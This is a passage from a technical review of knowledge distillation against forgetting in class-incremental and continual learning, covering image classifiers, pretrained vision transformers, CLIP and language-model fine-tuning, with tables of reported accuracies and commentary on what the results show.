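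The loss needs an extra network during training to estimate the shapes, but the classifier doesn't grow, so added capacity doesn't explain the first 12.6 points. It is still surprising that this loss gains so much more than the others. The shape of a cloud doesn't depend on which point belongs to which image, so the loss would not change if the features of a leopard and a tiger swapped places. Only the ordinary distillation and label terms prevent such a swap. Zang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, and an independent replication would help.

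### Gains from added capacity

Other recent methods combine a new loss with a larger network. *CLS*, by Sui, Zhong and colleagues, uses standardised logits and a loss that preserves the distances between images' outputs. It adds both to Dynamically Expandable Representation, which trains a new feature extractor at each step and freezes the earlier ones, and it adds a module that combines the features.

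On ten-step CIFAR-100, Learning without Forgetting ended at 21.5%, Dynamically Expandable Representation at 59.3% and the full method of Sui and colleagues at 62.2%. They describe these figures as accuracy on the newest task, but the figures must cover all classes, since fine-tuning scores only 9.0%. Most of the gain from 21.5% to 62.2% therefore comes from the expanding network, which usually also stores exemplars. Removing the standardised-logit loss from the full method lowered final accuracy from 62.3% to 60.7%, and removing the distance loss and the feature module as well left it at 60.7%. Dynamically Expandable Representation alone had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three runs, so the standardised-logit loss contributes a small gain at most.

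Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Class-Incremental Learning via Lightweight Plugins*, separate capacity from distillation more clearly. At each step they train the network with an existing method, including its distillation term if it has one. They then freeze the network and train an added plugin on the same data without distillation. The plugin is a pair of small convolutions whose output adds to that of a late layer. At test time the network computes features with every plugin, a small unit reduces the weight of the less relevant features, and the classifier uses them all.

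The table shows final accuracy with 2,000 exemplars. On ImageNet-100, the first step had 50 classes and each later step ten.

| Base method | ImageNet-100 | With plugins | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | With plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, no distillation | 43.2% | 49.6% | 39.3% | 41.8% |
| iCaRL | 53.6% | 54.1% | 41.3% | 44.3% |
| Bias Correction | 49.8% | 57.2% | 42.6% | 43.7% |
| Weight Aligning | 56.6% | 64.4% | 51.8% | 52.7% |

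On ImageNet-100 the plugins raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points while enlarging the feature extractor by less than 5%. Plain replay, which has no distillation term, gained 6.5 points, so the benefit doesn't depend on distillation. Longer training probably doesn't explain the gain, because Xu and colleagues also ran the base methods for the same total number of passes and kept the better result. The new features and a classifier trained on them could both contribute.

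Xu and colleagues also compared methods on ten-step CIFAR-100 with the same total memory, 23.5 megabytes, so methods with smaller networks could store more exemplars. Weight Aligning reached 59.0% with 7,431 exemplars, compared with 51.8% with 2,000 in the table above. Adding plugins, which took the space of 104 exemplars, raised its accuracy to 64.8%. Dynamically Expandable Representation with weight alignment reached 60.3% with a network ten times as large and 2,000 exemplars.

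## Tests in pretrained and language models

Most class-incremental results so far come from networks that started with random weights and learned their first features in step one. A network pretrained on a million or more photographs already has features that separate many of the classes it has yet to learn, so distillation may have less to protect.

### Distilling features through a projector

*Task-recency bias strikes back* (Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaGauss, an exemplar-free method that classifies images with Gaussians instead of a trained final layer. It stores the mean and covariance matrix of each class's feature vectors and assigns a test image to the class whose Gaussian fits best. Training on new classes changes the features of old ones, so the stored Gaussians go out of date. After each step, AdaGauss trains a small network on the current images to map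 old features to new ones, then uses it to update the old Gaussians.

Its distillation term penalises differences between the old features $\hat{\phi}$ and a transformed version of the new ones:

$$\lVert g(\phi(x)) - \hat{\phi}(x)\rVert^2$$

where the projector $g$ is a two-layer network that trains alongside the feature extractor. Suppose a leopard photograph's features change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Plain feature matching gives a penalty of 2, but a projector that swaps the two numbers back brings it to zero. The new features only need to contain enough information to rebuild the old ones, which leaves the extractor freer to learn.

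Rypeść and colleagues replaced this term with logit distillation in the same method, with ten steps per dataset. The projected version scored 1.4 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 higher on ImageNet-Subset, both from random weights, and 4.0 higher on 200 bird species (CUB) from a network pretrained on ImageNet. But projected distillation improved on no distillation by much less on CUB than on the other two datasets, which they attribute to the strong starting model. Since logit distillation scored lower than the projected version, it can have helped little on CUB, if at all.

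Learning without Forgetting also did poorly in long sequences when it started from a pretrained model. On the bird dataset, its final accuracy was 44.3% with five steps, 30.4% with ten and 19.4% with 20, while AdaGauss reached 60.4%, 55.8% and 47.4%.

### Pretrained vision transformers

Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, found a much larger benefit. They fine-tuned a large image transformer through low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. After each step they retrained the final layer on artificial features drawn from a stored Gaussian for every class, so the layer was trained directly to tell leopards from wolves.

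The table shows final accuracy after ten steps for models that started from supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-R contains unusual renderings of ImageNet classes. The drift correction moves the old Gaussians after each step, much as AdaGauss does. The distillation term is the squared error between old and new features.

| Dataset | Neither | Distillation | Drift correction | Both | Joint training |
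|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.6% | 86.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| Cars | 54.5% | 75.6% | 74.1% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 68.6% | 74.0% | 77.1% | 79.5% | 82.7% |

Distillation added 5 to 21 points on its own, but only 2 to 7 on top of the drift correction. That explains part of the small gain in AdaGauss, which always moves its Gaussians, but not all of it, because distillation added the most on top of the correction for the birds here. With a second transformer, pretrained without labels, distillation added 6 to 13 points alone and 2 to 3 with the correction.

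Learning without Forgetting reached 88.0% on CIFAR-100 with the supervised transformer, compared with 32.8% for the randomly initialised network in Rypeść and colleagues' tables. On the cars dataset it reached only 49.9%. CIFAR-100 results probably overstate how well pretrained models perform, since many of the dataset's classes have direct counterparts in ImageNet.

### Higher accuracy, but more to forget

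Liu, Huttunen and Honkala (2025), in *Low-Complexity Inference in Continual Learning via Compressed Knowledge Transfer*, ran Learning without Forgetting on a small network, MobileNetV2, with and without ImageNet pretraining. They report final accuracy and the average change in accuracy on each step since the network learned it. The accuracy just after learning, calculated from these two measures, is shown here with the accuracy after ten steps.

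| Dataset | Random start, after learning | Random start, at the end | Pretrained, after learning | Pretrained, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 51% | 12% | 60% | 19% |
| Aircraft | 36% | 12% | 68% | 35% |
| Cars | 27% | 9% | 71% | 41% |

Measured in points, the pretrained network forgot slightly more than the randomly initialised one on CIFAR-100 and considerably more on aircraft and cars. But it had learned more, and on aircraft and cars it kept more than half of what it had learned, while the other network kept about a third.

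Liu and colleagues then replaced the old model with a larger one, a pretrained ResNet-34 that learned the same sequence and served as the teacher for the small network's old classes. Final accuracy rose to 40.2% on CIFAR-100, 40.5% on aircraft and 48.0% on cars. When both networks started from random weights, accuracy was 35.2% on CIFAR-100 but only 8.7% on aircraft and 6.2% on cars, which have about 64 and 41 training images per class. The large teacher learned too little from so few images to help the small network much.

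The teacher can also come from outside the training sequence. The few-shot method in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026) trains the student to copy how a vision foundation model relates images to each other. This distillation loss gave the largest gain in the paper's ablation. It used only images of the first step's classes, but it raised accuracy more on later classes. This is closer to Hinton's original use of distillation, since the teacher has information the student never had.

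### Vision-language models and zero-shot ability

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classifies a photograph by comparing its features with the text features of each class name. It can therefore score a leopard photograph against "wolf" before any incremental step has introduced wolves. This means the distillation term can include new classes.

CLIP can recognise many things that no step teaches, so distillation has more to protect than the classes from earlier steps. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce stand-ins for CLIP's pretraining data and for the earlier steps' images, and distils on those. The original pretraining data would be the ideal source, according to the paper, but it is unavailable. The teacher is the model from the previous step, not the original CLIP, so the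 teacher's mistakes on earlier classes pass to the student, as the paper notes.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy after the model had learned CIFAR-100 in steps. On ImageNet, three methods ended with higher accuracy than the original CLIP, and the paper's own method was 2.85% higher. Methods that replay old data lost more zero-shot accuracy than methods that don't, and the paper attributes this to overfitting on the classes being taught. A method can therefore do well on CIFAR-100 while damaging abilities that CIFAR-100 doesn't test.

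Replay may not be necessary for the taught classes either. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) reports 80.1% final accuracy on the birds without replay, against 76.2% for RAPF, one of the replay methods in *Mind the Gap*. These are complete methods, so the difference in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

### Next-token prediction with a fixed vocabulary

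A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that normally stays the same during fine-tuning. The old and new models therefore both have logits for tokens such as "Italy" and "Greece", and the distillation softmax can cover the whole vocabulary. Distillation then no longer leaves the offset between old and new classes free. It leaves free only a shift common to all logits, which doesn't change any prediction.

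The conflict between labels and distillation remains, in a milder form. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, add Li and Hoiem's term to ordinary fine-tuning with equal weight, $T = 0.5$ and the $T^2$ factor. (Derek Hoiem is one of them.) Suppose the old model is certain of the wrong token, and let $p$ be the new model's probability for the correct one. The two terms balance when

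$$(p - 1) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2} = 0$$

The first part is the cross-entropy gradient. The fraction in the second part is the new model's probability for the correct token at $T = 0.5$, and the factor of one half is $T^2 \cdot 1/T$. The solution is $p \approx 0.63$, so the new answer still ranks first. In step five, with a zero target for new classes, the corresponding probability was about 2%.

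Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it couldn't. They tracked its accuracy on other questions it had answered reliably beforehand. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this accuracy to 93% while the model learned the question format, then lowered it by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

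The old model was a snapshot taken after one pass over the known questions, so that it had already learned the format. With the distillation term, accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Accuracy ended at 91% with distillation, and between 78% and 84% with penalties on weight changes or other restrictions on the weights. On a general instruction-following dataset, distillation with the same settings cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

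To find out what causes the forgetting, they taught the model invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. After 10,000 such facts, accuracy on real places dropped 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the identifiers. After a million facts, the drops were 39 points and at most 4. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score it gives Greece as the location of Milan, in proportion to how similar its representations of the two places are. Hidekel and Raviv's formula for drift has the same structure, a correction multiplied by a similarity.

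Greece corresponds to wolf here, but it was already a possible answer and is the correct one for many old questions. Lowering its logit for every question would cause new mistakes, so the offset that corrects recency bias in image classifiers has no obvious counterpart. This experiment is not strictly class-incremental, since no answers were added to the model's output layer.

### Penalties for moving away from the earlier model

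If changed outputs cause forgetting, the size of the change should predict how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The same relation held in a small network trained on a variant of MNIST.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the measurement on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, larger divergence correlated moderately with more forgetting. On a set of biomedical questions, divergence often correlated negatively with forgetting how to follow instructions. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so neither result is firm. A mixed result is plausible, though, because outputs on new inputs are a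 poor guide to outputs on old inputs when the two sets of inputs are unrelated.

Two other papers penalise the divergence while replaying earlier data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), matching the old model's predictions on replayed pretraining text prevented forgetting better than ordinary next-token training on the same text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) replayed stand-ins for the pretraining data in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A penalty weight of 0.01 with replay almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced new learning. A weight of 0.001 without replay still reduced forgetting substantially, and the models learned the new task slightly better than with standard fine-tuning.

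Self-distillation fine-tuning avoids the conflict with the labels by changing the old model's input. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), the frozen old model receives the question and a worked answer, then rewrites the answer in its own words. The new model sees only the question and is trained towards the rewrite, which contains the new information in wording that is natural for the old model. This might help because, as *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes, forgetting comes from training on tokens to which the earlier model assigns low probability. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term "self-distillation" for both this method and the use of an earlier snapshot, so a method with that name may or may not resemble Learning without Forgetting.

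Preventing forgetting doesn't always improve the final result. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system in which the language model gradually lost the ability to follow instructions, until its training score fell to zero. Penalizing divergence from the initial model prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training did not significantly improve performance.

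### An audit of the distillation term

The distillation term could help because the old model has learned the earlier tasks, or because any fixed reference stops the new model from drifting. Meng, Liu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026). They trained a language model on PP15, a standard sequence of 15 text-classification tasks, with one low-rank adapter shared by all tasks and 500 updates per task. They saved a snapshot after each task to use as a candidate old model. The table gives mean accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, averaged over five seeds.

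| Old model used in the distillation term | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.584 |
| Pretrained base, before any task | 0.659 |
| Latest snapshot | 0.703 |
| Random snapshot for each batch | 0.715 |
| Best snapshot for each batch (oracle) | 0.715 |
| Snapshot chosen by similarity | 0.724 |

The oracle uses the correct answers to pick the snapshot with the lowest cross-entropy on each batch, but it did no better than a random choice. Distillation with a random snapshot added 0.13 over no distillation, so Meng and colleagues credit the gain to having a reference at all rather than to choosing the right one.

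They also changed the loss to bring out whatever was specific to each old model. Every change did worse than plain distillation.

| Change to the distillation term | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 0.724 |
| Distil only where the old model is correct | 0.602 |
| Distil only the difference between snapshot and base | 0.516 |
| Amplify the snapshot's adapter fourfold | 0.493 |
| Push the new model away from the base (weight 0.001) | 0.234 |

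The last change left accuracy far below that of training without distillation. The first change, limiting distillation to correct answers, removed most of the gain, though it should have had little effect if distillation worked by passing on those answers. Three further variants scored between 0.600 and 0.681, and a sixth kind of change, blending training examples, made training collapse.

Other results fit the idea that distillation limits drift in general. Distilling during training beat distilling afterwards by 0.022 and 0.013 in two setups. Accuracy stayed between 0.673 and 0.683 as the weight of the distillation term varied from 0.1 to 2. Four methods that extract task knowledge from the snapshots in more elaborate ways scored 0.611 to 0.707, all below plain distillation. A snapshot's update direction predicted the immediate change in loss very well (a correlation of 0.93), but the benefit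 disappeared as training continued.

Meng and colleagues therefore call the term an anchor. It keeps the model near a region that all the snapshots share, and doesn't serve as a channel that transfers skills from one task to another. They give three reasons:

- Every batch comes with correct labels, so the old model's outputs add little information about the answers.
- All the snapshots are small modifications of one frozen base, so they pull in nearly the same direction.
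- Whatever is specific to one snapshot wears off during further training.

The first table doesn't support the strongest version of this claim. The untouched base model gave a little over half of the gain, and every snapshot gave clearly more. So something the model learned during the sequence helps, even if it hardly matters which snapshot supplies it.

PP15 is also a poor benchmark for detecting transfer. Meng and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned model with half a billion parameters ten times as much training data, and its accuracy on these tasks rose by only 0.02 on average. They argue that no method could show transfer on a benchmark with so little room for improvement. This weakens the evidence that distillation can't help with new tasks, but not the evidence about retaining old ones, where accuracy had plenty of room to rise.

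In another test, Meng and colleagues replayed old examples on eight more varied tasks with 50 examples each. Distilling each replayed batch from the snapshot of its own task gave 0.458, compared with 0.445 for a random snapshot and 0.439 for the latest one. They attributed the difference to drift in the latest snapshot, but the standard deviations were 0.024 to 0.033, so the order could be due to chance.

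They limit their conclusion to sequential training of small adapters on a frozen base. The conclusion probably doesn't carry over to a class-incremental image network trained from scratch, which has no frozen base to return to. In Deng and colleagues' replay experiments, for example, the content of the targets did matter.

### Successive teachers without labels

If labels make the old model's knowledge redundant, that knowledge should matter more without labels. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a student on the outputs of one teacher after another, without labels. The classes were the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each with five subclasses, and each of the five domains contained one subclass from every category. The first teacher had learned domains 0 and 1, the second 0 and 2, and the third 0 and 3. The categories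 never change, so this is domain-incremental learning.

When the student saw only images from domain 0, it reached 37.8% accuracy on domain 1 after distillation from the first teacher. Adding images from domain 4, which no teacher had seen, raised this to 77.2%. The student had never seen domain 1, so distillation did carry knowledge from the teacher. After distillation from the second teacher, accuracy on domain 1 dropped to 43.3%.

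Michel and colleagues then added a second distillation term, which matches the student to its own checkpoint from before it trained on the current teacher. The table shows accuracy after training on all three teachers, averaged over three runs.

| Distillation from | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average, domains 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current teacher only | 48.6% | 55.1% | 84.8% | 71.4% |
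| Also the checkpoint, on all images | 61.2% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| Also the checkpoint, on domain 4 only | 70.7% | 62.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

The checkpoint helped the student keep what it had learned from the first teacher but lowered its accuracy on the last teacher's domain. When handwritten digits replaced domain 4, the student's final accuracy averaged 59.8% with only the current teacher, and 54.3% and 57.3% with the two checkpoint versions. The runs varied by 8 to 9 points, so those results show no benefit from the checkpoint.
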